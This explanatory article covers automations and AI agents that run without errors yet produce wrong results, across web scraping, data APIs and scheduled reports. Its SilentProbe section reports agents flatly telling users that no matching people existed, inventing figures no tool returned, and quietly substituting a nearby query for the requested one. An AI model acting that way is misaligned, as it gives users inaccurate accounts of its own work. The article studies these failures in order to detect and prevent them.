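# Silent wrong results in automations that run without errors

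## What a silent wrong result is

A silent wrong result is an output that looks normal and comes with no error or warning, but does not match what the user wanted. An end-user automation can run from start to finish and still produce one. Such an automation is a script or agent workflow that someone uses to get their own work done, usually without reading its code. A script is a short program, and an agent is an AI model that acts through tools, for example by opening web pages, running code or sending email. Typical jobs are collecting prices from a website, pulling amounts out of invoices, combining spreadsheets and sending the result on a schedule.

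In late 2026, ordinary consumers are among the people who run these automations. On December 2, OpenAI opened its Dots, assistants that browse the web, send email and make purchases, to subscribers paying $20 a month (Forlini, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, 2026). More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts for Meta's rival agent, Muse, within a month and a half (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, 2026). A Dot has its own computer and can pull together data and write code (OpenAI, *Getting started with your dot*), so a person may well be relying on a script without having asked for one.

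Consider a shop owner who asks an agent to send the shop's margin for the past week every Monday morning. The agent writes a script. The script opens a supplier's online catalogue, which has 12 pages of 20 products, and copies 240 prices. It reads 60 invoices in PDF form. Between them, catalogue and invoices supply the cost of each product. The script then joins both to the sheet in which the shop records its sales, and emails the owner a single percentage. (To join two tables is to combine them by matching rows on a shared value, the key. Here the key is the product code.)

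### What error signals report

Software's standard error signals indicate only whether a machine could carry out an instruction, not whether it was the right instruction.

A script signals an error by raising an exception. *Errors and Exceptions*, a chapter of the official tutorial for Python, which agents often use for such work, defines exceptions as errors detected while a program is running. Adding the text "2" to the number 2 raises an exception, so the program stops and prints a message that names the problem. But Python allows two pieces of text to be joined, so adding the text "2" to the text "2" produces "22" without an exception. If those were two quantities from an invoice, the script would continue with a total of 22 instead of 4.

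A program can also catch an exception and continue. The tutorial shows a loop that prints "cannot open" for any file it fails to open and moves on to the next. Elsewhere it shows a handler that contains only the command "pass", which does nothing. Both have their uses. If the shop's script used the first approach when reading invoices, it would skip a damaged PDF and leave a line in a log. With the second, it would skip the PDF and leave no record. The tutorial advises programmers to catch only the exceptions they expect and let the others through. The shop owner cannot tell whether the agent followed that advice.

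When a script ends, it returns an exit status to the operating system, a number from 0 to 255. According to *Exit Status*, a page in GNU's manual for Bash, a shell that runs typed commands, zero means that the command succeeded "for the shell's purposes". Any other number means failure. A Python script that reaches its last line normally exits with zero, even if it calculated something incorrectly or skipped some invoices.

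Web servers attach a three-digit status code to every response. In RFC Editor's *HTTP Semantics*, the standard that defines these codes, a code beginning with 2 means that the server received, understood and accepted the request. A 200 means that the request succeeded, and for an ordinary page request the response then contains a representation of whatever is at that address. The server therefore returns a 200 with the first page of the supplier's catalogue, although that page holds only a twelfth of the prices the owner needs. Other codes indicate less complete results. A 202 means that the server has accepted a request but not yet completed it, and a 206 marks partial content and comes with details of which part the server sent. But a server sends a 206 when a program has requested only a range of a file, so the code doesn't apply to a 12-page catalogue when the server delivers each page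 whole.

A server can also send a 200 without doing what the request specified. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) calls a response a "silent failure" if it has a success status but its content does not answer the request. (An API is an interface that one program uses to request data or services from another.) The service may have ignored a filter, misread a condition or capped a total, and nothing in the response shows the error.

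Tests with planted faults suggest that a clean run establishes little. In these tests, someone deliberately puts errors into a program or its data to see whether a check finds them. In *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (2026), agents built computer models of production lines, and an automatic gate checked that each model would build and run. The researchers put 45 defects into correct models. The gate rejected only four, all of them missing connections that stopped the line. Wrong units, routings and capacities got through because models with these errors still build and run. A wrong unit in a sales report's price column gets past the same kind of gate for the same reason.

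### Four ways a run can end

A run gives a correct result when the margin that arrives on Monday is right, and a silent wrong result when the margin is wrong but nothing indicates the error. A loud failure produces a crash, an error message or a refusal. A non-delivery is a run that ends without any usable output.

Loud failure and non-delivery often coincide, since a script that crashes halfway usually sends no email, but either can happen without the other. If the owner's computer was switched off at seven o'clock, neither a report nor an error message arrives. If the script emails the margin with a list of three invoices it could not open, the failure is loud, but the owner still has a number and a reason to treat it carefully. In all of these cases the owner has some reason to hold back. A silent wrong result gives no such reason, so the owner may reprice half the shop based on it.

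*Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) separates the outcomes in much the same way. Its audit of data-analysis agents counts non-deliveries apart from silent errors, meaning plausible but incorrect outputs that arrive with no sign of failure. In one case, an agent was asked to place two top-five rankings side by side. It merged the tables without a rule for pairing the rows, so every row of the first was matched with every row of the second, producing a tidy table of 25 rows instead of five. Anyone who knew to expect five rows would notice the error, but it still counts as silent because the term describes only what the run reported.

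Some automations go beyond omitting a warning and confirm something that did not happen. *FlowCheck* (Vir, Chilton and colleagues, 2026) studies web applications that people build by describing them to an AI, and gives the example of a shopping page with a field for promotional codes. When a customer enters a valid code, the program multiplies the total by 0.8 and displays "Discount applied!", but it neither saves nor shows the reduced total.

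When a standing task goes wrong, the wrong result can be no output at all. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* lists, among everyday uses, watching several websites for apartments that match the user's budget and preferences. Suppose a dot searches with the wrong budget and finds nothing. The user gets no message, just as they would if the search were right and no such apartment existed. A warning after every empty search would expose the mistake, but it would also cause many false alarms, which are warnings about correct results.

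### Intent and the oracle

Whether the margin is right depends on intent, meaning what the user wanted the automation to do, whether or not the request spelled it out. The owner who typed "margin" might mean the share of sales revenue left after paying for the goods, or might also want delivery charges subtracted. The same percentage would be correct in the first case and wrong in the second. Yan and colleagues point out that turning a question into code commits an agent to a source, a scope, a meaning for each field and a statistical definition, and that successful execution does not confirm any of these choices. The script contains the agent's choices but not the owner's intent, so no exception or status code can compare the two.

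That comparison needs an oracle, which is any means of deciding whether an output is correct, such as a known answer, a rule or an expert. The owner has no known answer for the weekly margin, because the report exists to calculate it. Software testers call this the oracle problem. Partial oracles are easier to find. If the catalogue should list 240 products, a list of 228 is wrong, but the count doesn't show whether the 228 prices are right. An accountant could settle most of the remaining questions but would charge for the work.

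### The stages of the weekly report

The report passes through seven stages, and a silent error can enter at any of them.

| Stage | What happens | One possible silent error |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The agent turns the owner's sentence into a script | The script computes margin as a share of cost instead of a share of sales |
| Catalogue | The script copies 240 prices from 12 pages | It copies one page twice and another not at all |
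| Sales sheet | The script requests last week's rows from an online spreadsheet service | The service ignores the dates and returns every row |
| Invoices | The script extracts products, quantities and amounts from 60 PDFs | It takes the amount before a discount for the amount paid |
| Join | The script matches costs to sales by product code | Products whose codes differ in format between tables drop out |
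| Calculation | The script computes the margin | It counts refunded sales as sales |
| Email | The agent's script sends the figure with a sentence of explanation | The sentence mentions 60 invoices although the script read fewer |

Any of these errors can occur without interrupting the run, and each later stage uses whatever the earlier stages produce. A join handles a price the same way whether the script copied it from the right page or the wrong one.

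Three measures help describe what has gone wrong with data on its way to the output. Completeness is the share of expected records that the output contains, so a list with 228 of the 240 prices is 95 percent complete. Freshness is how recent the data is compared with what the task needs. A price from last Friday may be recent enough for a weekly margin but useless if the supplier changes prices every hour. Coverage is how much of a source the agent or script has inspected. An agent that looked at three invoices before writing the code to read all 60 has a coverage of three and has not seen the layout of the other 57. Coverage limits what anyone can conclude from not finding something. Yan and colleagues note that a complete list of the values in a column can show that a value is absent, while a preview of the first rows cannot.

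### Why the user seldom notices

The owner opens the email and finds a percentage in the same place as last week. A margin of 3 percent or 90 percent would look odd, but one that is off by a few points looks plausible. *SilentProbe* (2026), a study of commercial data services, similarly observes that an empty search result looks suspicious, while a large, well-formed one does not. An error is even harder to notice if it has been there since the first Monday, because the owner is used to the wrong figure. When somebody fixes the script, the correct figure will look like a mistake.

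Reading the script is not much of an option either. Vir and colleagues describe people who build software through an AI as judging it mainly by using it, not by inspecting the code, and cite research in which such people struggled to evaluate generated code. A user can at least try the buttons in an application, but the shop's report is one number in an email, with nothing to click to see which invoices went into it.

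The remaining option is to check by hand. At half a minute per price and two minutes per invoice, checking 240 prices and 60 invoices takes four hours every week, which is time the owner set up the automation to save. A spot check is faster but much less likely to catch errors. If 12 of the 240 prices are wrong, a random sample of ten has about a 41 percent chance of including at least one of them. If the 12 prices are missing from the output instead, sampling the output will never find them.

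Running the script again is easy, but the same code on the same data normally gives the same answer. Having the agent attempt the task again may not be much more informative. *Confident and Wrong* (2026), a study of coding agents, found that a model that had misread a task produced nearly the same wrong fix on each of its five runs. An owner who took that agreement as confirmation would trust the wrong figure more than before.

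## Partial and outdated data from web pages

The shop's script collects the supplier's prices by scraping, which means downloading web pages and copying chosen values out of them. It downloads each catalogue page in turn, copies the product codes and prices, and saves them in a table after the last page. Suppose that one Monday it reads only 10 of the 12 pages and saves 200 of the 240 prices without any error message.

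### Pages that arrive without their content

A server can return a 200 status code with a page that refuses access. For *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, Zhang (2026) used a simple program to request 7,293 pages in October 2026, from popular websites to sources that AI systems had cited. About 60 percent of the requests returned a 200, and 20.9 percent of those responses lacked the page's main content. An AI model classified the responses and somewhat overcounted those with missing content. On the part of the data where a second model reviewed a sample, the estimate fell from 25.5 to 20.0 percent, so one in five is a fair summary.

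Bot checks, access-denied notices, cookie notices, error messages and homepages came back in place of the content. If the script's session with the supplier expires, the server may send a login form with a 200 status code instead of page 1 of the catalogue. A script that requires at least one price per page then crashes, which makes the failure visible, but one that copies however many prices it finds copies none and keeps running.

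A script that has been logged out could also save all 240 rows with the wrong prices, because some suppliers show trade prices only to logged-in customers and list prices to everyone else. *Should we trust web scraped data?* (Foerderer, 2023) describes how sites also vary their content by browser, language and location. An owner who opens the same page to check may therefore see different prices from those the script received.

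Servers sometimes send a 200 (success) status code for pages that do not exist. Zhang requested made-up addresses, and 13.1 percent of the sites that answered sent a 200. Some of these responses look so real that the model used to sort them misclassified 28 of 172 as ordinary content. A script that raises the page number until a request fails might never stop on such a site, or might save the homepage's special offers as if they were another page of results.

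### Content that loads later

On popular sites, most of the unusable responses were empty frames or partial pages. The menu and footer arrive first, and code in the page then fetches the products. A program that downloads the page without running that code gets a product grid containing only the word "Loading".

In Zhang's test, opening the pages in an automated browser produced the main content for 75 percent of the empty frames, although the typical page took 19.7 seconds instead of 1.6. When a person opened 47 of the pages in an ordinary browser, three had content that the automated browser had missed.

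A script can also miss content that loads only when a visitor scrolls. Some catalogues load another 20 products each time a visitor nears the bottom of the page, so a script that doesn't scroll would save the first 20 and treat the page as finished. Zhang's automated browser waited up to eight seconds for a page to finish loading and then saved the text without scrolling, so the comparison would not expose this loss.

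### Selecting the price

The script finds the prices with a selector, an instruction that points to a place in the page's code, such as the first price in each product box. *Web Data Extraction, Applications and Techniques* (Ferrara, De Meo and colleagues, 2012) notes that sites change their structure without warning and that even minor changes can break a selector. A broken selector that finds nothing is fairly easy to notice. *Automatic Wrapper Adaptation by Tree Edit Distance Matching* (Ferrara and Baumgartner, 2011) calls it "usually even worse" when the program keeps working after a small change and extracts incorrect data.

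Suppose the supplier starts a promotion and puts the old price, crossed out, in front of the new one. The selector still takes the first price in each box, so the table has 240 rows of plausible amounts but lists the old price for every discounted product.

A selector can also be wrong from the start because its author saw too few pages. *Co-Scraper* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) had a small AI model write scrapers from three sample pages per site, then tested them on the rest of the site. On pages about cars, books, restaurants and four other subjects, the scrapers got 90.4 percent of the fields exactly right. But each page had three to five fields, and only 70.7 percent of pages had every field right. An owner who spot-checks only the three sample pages will learn little about the others.

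### Moving to the next page

Many scrapers follow the "next" link until there isn't one. If the request for page 11 of 12 returns a bot check with HTTP status 200, that page has no products and no "next" link. The loop ends as it would after page 12, and the script saves only the 200 prices from the first 10 pages.

The same table can result if the agent wrote the script when the catalogue had ten pages and hard-coded that number. Changes during the scrape cause smaller losses. If the supplier deletes a product from page 1 while the script is reading page 5, the first product on page 6 moves to the end of page 5, and the script never reads it.

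An agent that browses the pages itself may deliberately stop reading before the end. *WebChallenger* (2026) describes a web agent that reads long lists in chunks. After each chunk, a language model decides whether to end the search early to avoid reading the rest. This makes sense for finding the cheapest product in a list sorted by price, but if the request is to copy every product, one premature decision leaves out all the products in the unread chunks.

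The saved table doesn't show that rows are missing, and a quality score may not either. *Making Failure Safe* (Chen, 2026) presents a system for scheduled web collection that is meant to make failures explicit. It tries each new scraper on a small sample and scores the result by fixed rules. These check whether the expected fields are present, contain values and match the request, whether attachments are valid, and whether the run had errors. A table with only 200 of 240 rows, all fully completed, could get full marks because none of the rules counts missing records. The system does keep the original pages from its trial runs, so it can distinguish a price that was absent from the site from one that the scraper failed to read.

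### How missing prices shift the average

The effect on an average depends on which 40 prices are missing. Suppose the 240 products cost $1, $2, $3 and so on up to $240, with a true average of $120.50. If the site lists the cheapest products first, the script misses the 40 most expensive and the average falls to $100.50. If the most expensive come first, it rises to $140.50. If the order is unrelated to price, losing 40 products would typically move the average by about $2.

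The records a scraper misses often differ systematically from the ones it captures. Foerderer obtained two weeks of records from the operator of a question-and-answer site and calculated what a scraper would have missed. Ten minutes after posting, 2.1 percent of answers were gone, and after eight hours, 5.4 percent were. The remaining answers were longer and had better ratings than the full set, perhaps because moderators removed poor ones quickly. Foerderer expects the opposite bias in apartment listings, since the best apartments are taken first.

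Some kinds of site are also harder to reach. *Verified Misguidance* (2026), a study of the sources that AI search tools cite, retrieved only 58.3 percent of 396,670 addresses. Retrieval failed most often for forums and least often for news sites, so community sources were underrepresented in the remaining data.

### How completely agents collect lists

*Beyond BeautifulSoup* (Bhardwaj, Diwan and Wang, 2026) tested what people with only basic skills could collect from 35 websites with ready-made AI tools. In two setups, an AI wrote a script using a common scraping library, either BeautifulSoup or Scrapy. In the other two, an agent collected the data itself. The table gives the share of runs that the study rated complete and correct on the 11 sites that were ordinary public pages.

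| Tool | Simple pages (4 sites) | Complex pages (7 sites) |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written script, BeautifulSoup | 93% | 80% |
| AI-written script, Scrapy | 82% | 20% |
| Claude | 100% | 57% |
| Simular.ai | 100% | 100% |

These figures are weak evidence about long lists. The Claude model, 3.5 Sonnet from 2024, was already old when the study appeared. More importantly, the prompts only required the two agents to load each home page, look for a known keyword or title, and record success or failure, so an agent could score 100 percent without copying a list.

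Other tests require agents to return the data itself. In *WebLists* (Bohra, Saroyan and colleagues, 2025), web agents recovered 31 percent of the expected data from interactive business sites. The paper's own agent, which turns its steps on one page into a program and replays it on similar pages, recovered 66 percent. *WideSearch* (Wong et al., 2026) counts a task as solved only if every row and cell of a table is right. The best system tested solved 7 percent of tasks, while several people checking one another's work came close to 100 percent when they had enough time.

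Newer models do better, but most of their tables still contain errors. OpenRouter's *WideSearch* (2026) reports runs of the same test from August 2026. The setup with the highest score for individual items, 84.0 percent, got 21 of 100 tables completely right. The models could read only search excerpts, so agents that open pages should do better. In one run, a model limited to a single search had to list all clinics of a certain type near an address in Fresno. It returned a neat table with three of the six.

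Whether longer lists are harder seems to depend on the source. *Ko-WideSearch* (Jeong, 2026) tested 20 agents on filling in 228 tables from Korean web sources. GPT-5.5 scored 92.8 out of 100 for listing the right items, yet only 19.3 percent of its tables were free of errors. Overall, the agents did about as well on tables with more than 30 rows as on those with 8 to 15. In *ScholarQuest* (2026), a test of searching for academic papers, the best agent found 40.5 percent of the relevant papers when there were 5 to 25, but 27.8 percent when there were 151 to 200. A likely reason for the difference is that many of Jeong's longest tables covered sports seasons, which are easy to list systematically, while papers on a topic are scattered. A supplier's catalogue is closer to a sports season in how easily it can be listed.

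Agents also miss records when no website is involved. In *MExAS*, Zhang, Roth and Wolfson (2026) stored collections of up to 291,000 documents on disk and asked agents to find every document that met a condition. GPT-6.1 Sol found 62.8 percent, GPT-6 Astra 69.6 percent and Claude Opus 5.5 81.9 percent. The two OpenAI models mostly read a sample, wrote search rules based on it and applied them to the rest. Sol's share fell from 80.0 percent on a tenth of each collection to 48.4 percent on the full collections, and Astra's fell from 84.3 to 53.1 percent. Opus usually divided the documents among helper agents, and its share stayed above 80 percent at about nine times the cost of Sol. When agents collect data from live websites, blocked and half-loaded pages add to these losses.

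### Old data that looks new

A complete table can still be out of date. The script may receive a cached page, a copy that the supplier's server, a network in between or the scraping software has kept to save time. The request still returns a 200 (success) status, but the prices may be from last week.

A leftover file has the same effect. Suppose the script downloads the catalogue as "prices.csv" and then opens the file with that name. If the download fails and the script catches the exception and continues, it opens last Monday's file, which has the right name, the right columns and 240 rows. Deleting the old file before each download would make the script stop with an error instead.

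Dates on a page can mislead too. "Last updated" may refer to the page's text or design instead of its prices, and some pages print today's date on every visit. Time zones can move records from one week to another. If the shop is in Los Angeles and its sales service stores times in UTC, the international reference time, a sale at 5 p.m. on a Sunday in December has Monday's date. A weekly report by UTC date leaves out that Sunday evening's sales and includes the previous Sunday evening's, so the total looks normal.

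An automation can also make the reverse error and mistake a failed download for a change. Zhang compared web pages that AI systems had cited with the text those pages contained in 2023. When Zhang treated every HTTP 200 response as the real page, 21.9 percent of pages that had once supported a claim no longer seemed to. The figure fell to 5.8 percent after Zhang excluded unusable responses. An agent watching for price changes could similarly mistake a block page for evidence that the supplier has discontinued a product.

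### Scheduled runs that do nothing

A scheduler starts the shop's script at seven every Monday and logs its exit status. Suppose the script first checks for new prices and stops if there are none. If the supplier moves its catalogue and leaves an empty page at the old address, the script finds no new prices and exits with status zero, which the scheduler logs as a success.

If the agent set up the script to send an email only when it has new data, the owner receives nothing, which is a non-delivery. If the agent set up a separate step to email whatever is in the report file, the owner gets last week's margin under today's date, which is a silent wrong result. The run time is a useful clue, because a job that normally takes several minutes has not read all 12 pages if it finishes in half a second.

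### Checking counts, pages and times

The simplest way to check completeness is to compare the data with the total the site displays. If the catalogue's first page shows "240 products" and the table has 200 distinct product codes, the script should stop or mention the difference in the email. It should count distinct codes because duplicate rows from a page copied twice can hide the fact that another page is missing. Too many rows are also a warning sign, for instance that a data service ignored a filter. Small differences may be false alarms, since the site's total might include products that are no longer on sale.

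*Prompt engineering for bibliographic web-scraping* (2026) describes a program that accounted for every link it reviewed in the catalogue of Spain's national library. Of the 62,786 links, 7,313 led to missing pages and 55,473 produced records. The program also logged 5,407 jumps in the record numbers. A jump can mean that the program missed a record or that the library never used the number, so the log only shows where to check for missing records.

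For individual pages, Zhang tested a few simple rules that, unlike checks learned from earlier extractions, need no record of past runs. They flag a page if it has fewer than 930 characters of text, if a request for an inner page ends at the homepage, or if the page resembles the site's response to a made-up address. Together the rules caught 86 percent of unusable responses and wrongly flagged about 6 percent of usable ones. When made-up addresses were left out of the test set, the rules caught 79 percent. A language model reading the same text caught only 57 percent, largely because it mistook empty frames for content. The rules can also be used to choose which pages to reopen in an automated browser. Reopening only the flagged pages gave about as much usable content as reopening all of them, and took 5.8 seconds per page instead of 20.6.

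To check freshness, the script should save with each price the time it retrieved the page and, if the site gives it, the time the supplier published the price, both with their time zones. A cached page retrieved this morning has a recent retrieval time but an old publication time. An old retrieval time points to a leftover file or an idle run. Jeong attaches an "as of" date to questions whose answers change, and the owner's email could similarly include "costs as of December 4".

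### Estimating missing records from two scrapes

Many sites don't display a total, but two scrapes can provide an estimate, using a method biologists use to count animals. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (2023) explains it with fish. A biologist catches seven fish, marks and releases them, and later makes a second catch. If 40 percent of the second catch have marks, the seven were probably about 40 percent of all the fish, which suggests a total of about 17, close to the actual 18 in the example.

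In a scrape, the product codes serve as marks. If the first scrape returns n₁ records, the second returns n₂, and m records appear in both, the estimated total is n₁ × n₂ / m, which *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) gives as the Lincoln–Petersen estimator. Suppose the scrapes return 180 and 190 records, with 171 in common. The first scrape contains 90 percent of the records in the second, so it probably contains about 90 percent of the whole catalogue, which puts the total at about 180 / 0.9 = 200 records. The two scrapes together hold 199 different records, which suggests that about one is missing from both.

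The method assumes that a record found by one scrape is no more likely than any other to turn up in the second. That assumption fails when both scrapes miss the same pages. If the supplier has 240 products but both scrapes stop after page 10, both draw on the same 200 products. They could then produce exactly the figures above, and the owner would think the data was complete while 40 products were missing. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026) describes an early example from 1998, when Lawrence and Giles estimated the web's size from the overlap between six search engines. They noted that the overlap is larger when engines tend to index the same pages, so their estimate was only a lower bound.

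The second scrape should therefore go through the catalogue in a different order. If one scrape starts with the cheapest products, the other starts with the most expensive, and both stop after ten pages, they share 160 products. The estimate is 200 × 200 / 160 = 250. This is slightly too high because every product missing from one scrape is in the other, but it shows that each scrape is incomplete, and the two tables together contain all 240 products. The scrapes should also run close together. Products that the supplier adds or removes in between cannot appear in both, which raises the estimate even if neither scrape missed anything.

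## Data services that ignore or misread a query

After collecting prices, the shop's script requests last week's sales from the online spreadsheet service where the shop records them, using the service's API (its interface for other programs). Such a request usually contains parameters, which are named settings such as "start_date=2026-11-30" or "status=paid". A parameter that narrows the results is a filter. A service that can't interpret a filter may return an error, but it may also return every sale since the shop opened, or none.

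The agent learns which parameters exist from the service's documentation, which may include a schema, a description that software can read and enforce. A schema lists the parameters and can restrict each one, for instance to a date pattern, a range of numbers or a fixed list of words. The OpenAPI Initiative's *OpenAPI Specification v3.2.0* defines a standard format for such descriptions, to remove "guesswork in calling a service". But a schema can also allow any text for a parameter and state the rule only in a sentence such as "Order status, e.g. 'paid'". A model can read that sentence, but a program that checks requests cannot enforce it.

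Suppose the script requests orders with the status "completed", but the service uses "paid" instead. The service finds no matches and returns an empty list with a 200 (success) status code. A correct request would get the same response if the shop had been closed all week, so the script can't use the response to distinguish a lack of sales from an unrecognized status.

### Four calls to one service

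*SilentProbe*, published in September 2026, examines when services fail in this way and what AI agents then tell their users. It begins with four calls to a commercial service that finds people by job and employer. The calls differ only in how two filters are written, and all four returned HTTP status 200 with no error message.

| Call | Company size | Seniority | People found |
|---|---|---|---|
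| 1 | 51,200 | vp | 28,417 |
| 2 | 51,200 | vice_president | 0 |
| 3 | 51-200 | vp | 160,884 |
| 4 | (no filter) | vp | 160,884 |

The service abbreviates vice president to "vp" and expects a comma between the lowest and highest number of employees. Call 2 spells out the title and returns no people, which could be misread to mean that companies of that size have no vice presidents.

Call 3 has a hyphen instead of the comma, and its count equals that of call 4, which has no size filter. Call 1, which has the range written correctly, returns only 28,417 vice presidents at companies with 51 to 200 employees, so the service must have ignored the range in call 3. More than 130,000 of the people returned by call 3 don't meet the condition.

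If the spreadsheet service ignored the dates in the shop's request in the same way, the email would report the average margin since the shop opened instead of last week's.

### Comparing three calls

The researchers turned this reasoning into an automatic test of a kind called a metamorphic test. For each parameter, the test makes a base call without the parameter (C), a call with a valid value (A) and a call with an altered value (B). It reduces each response to a signature, written sig, made up of the number of results and a fingerprint of the first five records. Comparing the signatures shows what the service did with the altered value.

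| Response to the altered value | Classification |
|---|---|
| An error | Honest error |
| sig(B) = sig(A) | Normalised: the service understood the variant |
| B is empty and A is not | Silent empty |
| sig(B) = sig(C) | Silent drop: the filter had no effect |
| Anything else | Silent coercion: the service took the value to mean something else |

Call 2 above is a silent empty, and call 3 is a silent drop. In a silent coercion, a service might read 12/06 as June 12 when the script uses it for December 6.

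The alterations imitate mistakes that a language model could plausibly make, including synonyms, capital letters, a different way of writing a range and a misspelled parameter name.

Without controls, the test would have produced false positives. The researchers excluded 42 of the 135 parameters they tried because even a valid value left the result unchanged, so an ignored value would have looked no different. They excluded another 22 because the service rejected the supposedly valid value, which left 71. They also skipped services whose base call returned nothing, since a filter can't narrow an empty list.

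Live databases change between calls, too. One query returned 3,216,043 records and, two calls later, 3,216,042. The test therefore makes the base call twice and allows for small differences. When the two base calls didn't match, the researchers discarded the results, including 17 that they would otherwise have counted as silent coercion. One vendor used the same error code for bad requests and for too many requests, so the researchers repeated every rejected call to see whether the error recurred.

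The first of these controls probably makes the count of silent failures too low, because a service that ignores a parameter even when its value is valid looks the same as one where the filter happens to make no difference.

### Rules in the schema and rules in prose

The researchers first checked how often schemas contain rules that software can enforce, using 2,501 public API descriptions with 721,320 parameters. Only 15.2 percent of the parameters had any machine-checkable restriction, and 7.5 percent had a list of permitted values. Many of the others, such as a person's name, may not need a restriction. But 40.1 percent of the descriptions stated at least one rule in prose that was missing from the schema.

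One test sent 219 altered calls to services from 27 vendors. The services understood 47 of them. Of the rest, 111 broke a machine-checkable rule, and none of these failed silently. The other 61 broke a rule stated only in prose, and 44 of these failed silently.

This contrast is limited evidence of how the vendors themselves handle bad requests. The researchers reached all of them through Monid, a company that offers many data services through one account and checks each request against the schema before passing it on. Monid's check produced 110 of the 111 honest errors, so the vendors never received those requests. The result shows that a rule in the schema lets software in front of a service catch mistakes, but not that vendors with good schemas reject bad requests themselves. A script that contacts a vendor directly has the same protection only if something on its own side checks the request.

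Monid's error messages were also more useful than the vendors'. All 113 of its rejections included the name of the faulty parameter and the permitted values, so an agent could correct the call. In their 14 rejections, the vendors said only that the input was invalid.

### Adding the permitted words to the schema

To see whether agents make such mistakes unprompted, the researchers gave 12 AI models everyday requests, such as finding human resources staff at US companies. One parameter took a department name. The service accepted 18 terms for it, but the parameter's description gave only one example, "executive". The accepted term for human resources was "hr", and "human_resources" returned nothing. In 88 attempts, no model chose an accepted term. On two other parameters, whose descriptions listed the accepted terms, the models failed in only 9 of 178 attempts.

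The researchers then put the list of departments into the schema and changed nothing else. Failures fell from 88 of 88 to 0 of 89. With the list, the model sees the permitted words when it writes the request, and software can reject any other word. This check is still necessary, since 3 of 395 calls in this part of the experiment used a value outside the list.

The improvement is striking, but it concerns one parameter of one service, and a permitted word may still be the wrong one. One task was to find engineers, yet none of the accepted terms that the researchers identified means engineering. A model that sends "it" (for IT) gets records back and passes the test, although an IT department employs people who aren't engineers and many engineers work elsewhere. Similarly, in a small pilot with one AI model, schemas reduced badly formed calls but not well-formed calls that were wrong for the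 task (Sigdel and Baral, 2026, *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*).

Models can choose some parameter values correctly without a documented list. Another service did not document the values for its language parameter, and full names such as "English" returned nothing. Every model still used "en", "es" or "fr", because these codes belong to a well-known international standard. By the same logic, a script is likely to use the correct currency code, such as "USD", but may well use the wrong labels for a service's own order statuses.

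Offering fewer parameters also helps. When the researchers showed the models all 20 parameters of one service, every call from two of the models included a value they couldn't have known. One put an asterisk in every field, apparently as a wildcard, although the documentation didn't mention one. The researchers had to cut the list to three parameters before they could test the one they wanted to study.

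### What the agents told users

An empty result does no harm if the agent recognises it as suspicious. In 192 further runs of *SilentProbe*, the models received the service's real responses and could retry before answering. Zero records were returned at the end of 94 of these runs.

In 11 of the 94 cases (12 percent), the agent tried a different value, which the study counts as detecting the failure. None of the 11 found the right value. When looking for information security staff, agents tried "information security", then "security", then "cybersecurity" or "infosec", but the accepted term was "it", which they could not have found by trying synonyms. Another agent removed the department filter while looking for engineers and got 42,619,384 records. Reporting that number would have replaced a silent empty with a silent drop, since the count ignored the department.

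In 41 percent of the 94 runs, the agent told the user that no such people existed, and in 28 percent it did so without qualification. One answer was "There are no people working in engineering roles at US companies." In 12 percent the agent invented a figure, such as 5 to 7 million engineers, that no tool had returned. The models didn't claim that nobody existed when the query used an accepted term and returned real records, so the empty results caused these claims.

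Most answers hedged, some by mentioning that the database might be incomplete or that the filter might need a different value. The categories overlap because an answer could hedge and still claim that nobody existed. A hedge is better than a flat denial, but it still leaves the user without a number and with less information about the failed query than the agent had.

A model would be more likely to answer honestly if the data service returned an explicit error. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) found in *Fabrication After Tool Failure* that one model never made up a value or gave a false excuse when its tool reported an error, but did so in 8.1 percent of cases when the tool reported success with an empty result.

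### When the agent weakens the request

The researchers repeated the experiment with services from two more vendors and got no silent empties in 355 calls. However, one of these services, which lists cars for sale, had a different problem. Its documentation describes the condition filter as "used or new", but the filter also accepts "cpo", for certified pre-owned, meaning used cars that come with an inspection and a guarantee. When the task was to find certified pre-owned cars, the models searched for "used" in all 23 calls and received 21 plausible listings of the wrong kind.

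*SilentProbe* calls this a semantic downgrade, meaning that the agent replaces the request with the closest one that the documented terms can express. The documentation's wording seems to determine which error occurs. Models tend to invent terms when the documentation gives a single example, and to use only the listed terms when it gives a list that looks complete, even if the term they need is missing.

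The three-call test cannot detect a semantic downgrade. "Used" is a valid value, the service applied it correctly, and the result is neither empty nor equal to the unfiltered one. The error is that the agent requested something other than what the user wanted, and finding it requires knowing the user's intent, whereas the test uses only the request.

Listing all the accepted conditions in the schema reduced downgrades from 23 of 179 calls to 0 of 176. That works only if the service accepts a condition that matches what the user wants. Suppose the shop's sales service labels orders "paid" or "refunded" but has no label for partial refunds. A script that requests "paid" orders may count a partly refunded sale at full price. No schema can fix this, but the agent could tell the owner that it chose the nearest available label.

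### Services that ignore filters by design

Ignoring an unknown parameter is sometimes deliberate. FHIR, a standard for exchanging and searching medical records from the health data standards body HL7, advises servers to ignore parameters they don't recognise and to return an empty result for a medical code they don't know. By these rules, the empty result in call 2 would be the right response to a term the service doesn't know. Ignoring the range in call 3 would be wrong, because FHIR advises servers to return an error when a value is in the wrong format.

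In a draft of the same document, HL7 gives two reasons for ignoring unknown parameters. Software between the user's program and the server may add parameters that the program can't control, and rejecting them would make valid searches fail. The program can also see which filters the server applied, because every response must list them. The standard requires programs to read that list, and a dropped filter goes unnoticed only if a program doesn't read it.

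A program can also ask for strict handling, where the server returns an error for any unknown parameter. *RFC 7240* (Snell, 2014) defines the general web mechanism for stating such preferences. Under FHIR, servers should honour the request but don't have to, so a script still needs to read the list.

### Evidence from other services

*SilentProbe* doesn't establish how common silent failures are across data services. The live tests covered only read-only services that were available through Monid, cost no more than two cents per call and allowed the researchers to construct a valid request. The 172 cases behind the main comparison aren't independent, because several altered calls often concerned the same parameter. The experiments with AI models covered only three vendors.

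All four authors disclose that they are also affiliated with Monid. They point out that the findings reflect badly on the vendors whose services Monid offers, but the findings also support using the kind of check that Monid performs.

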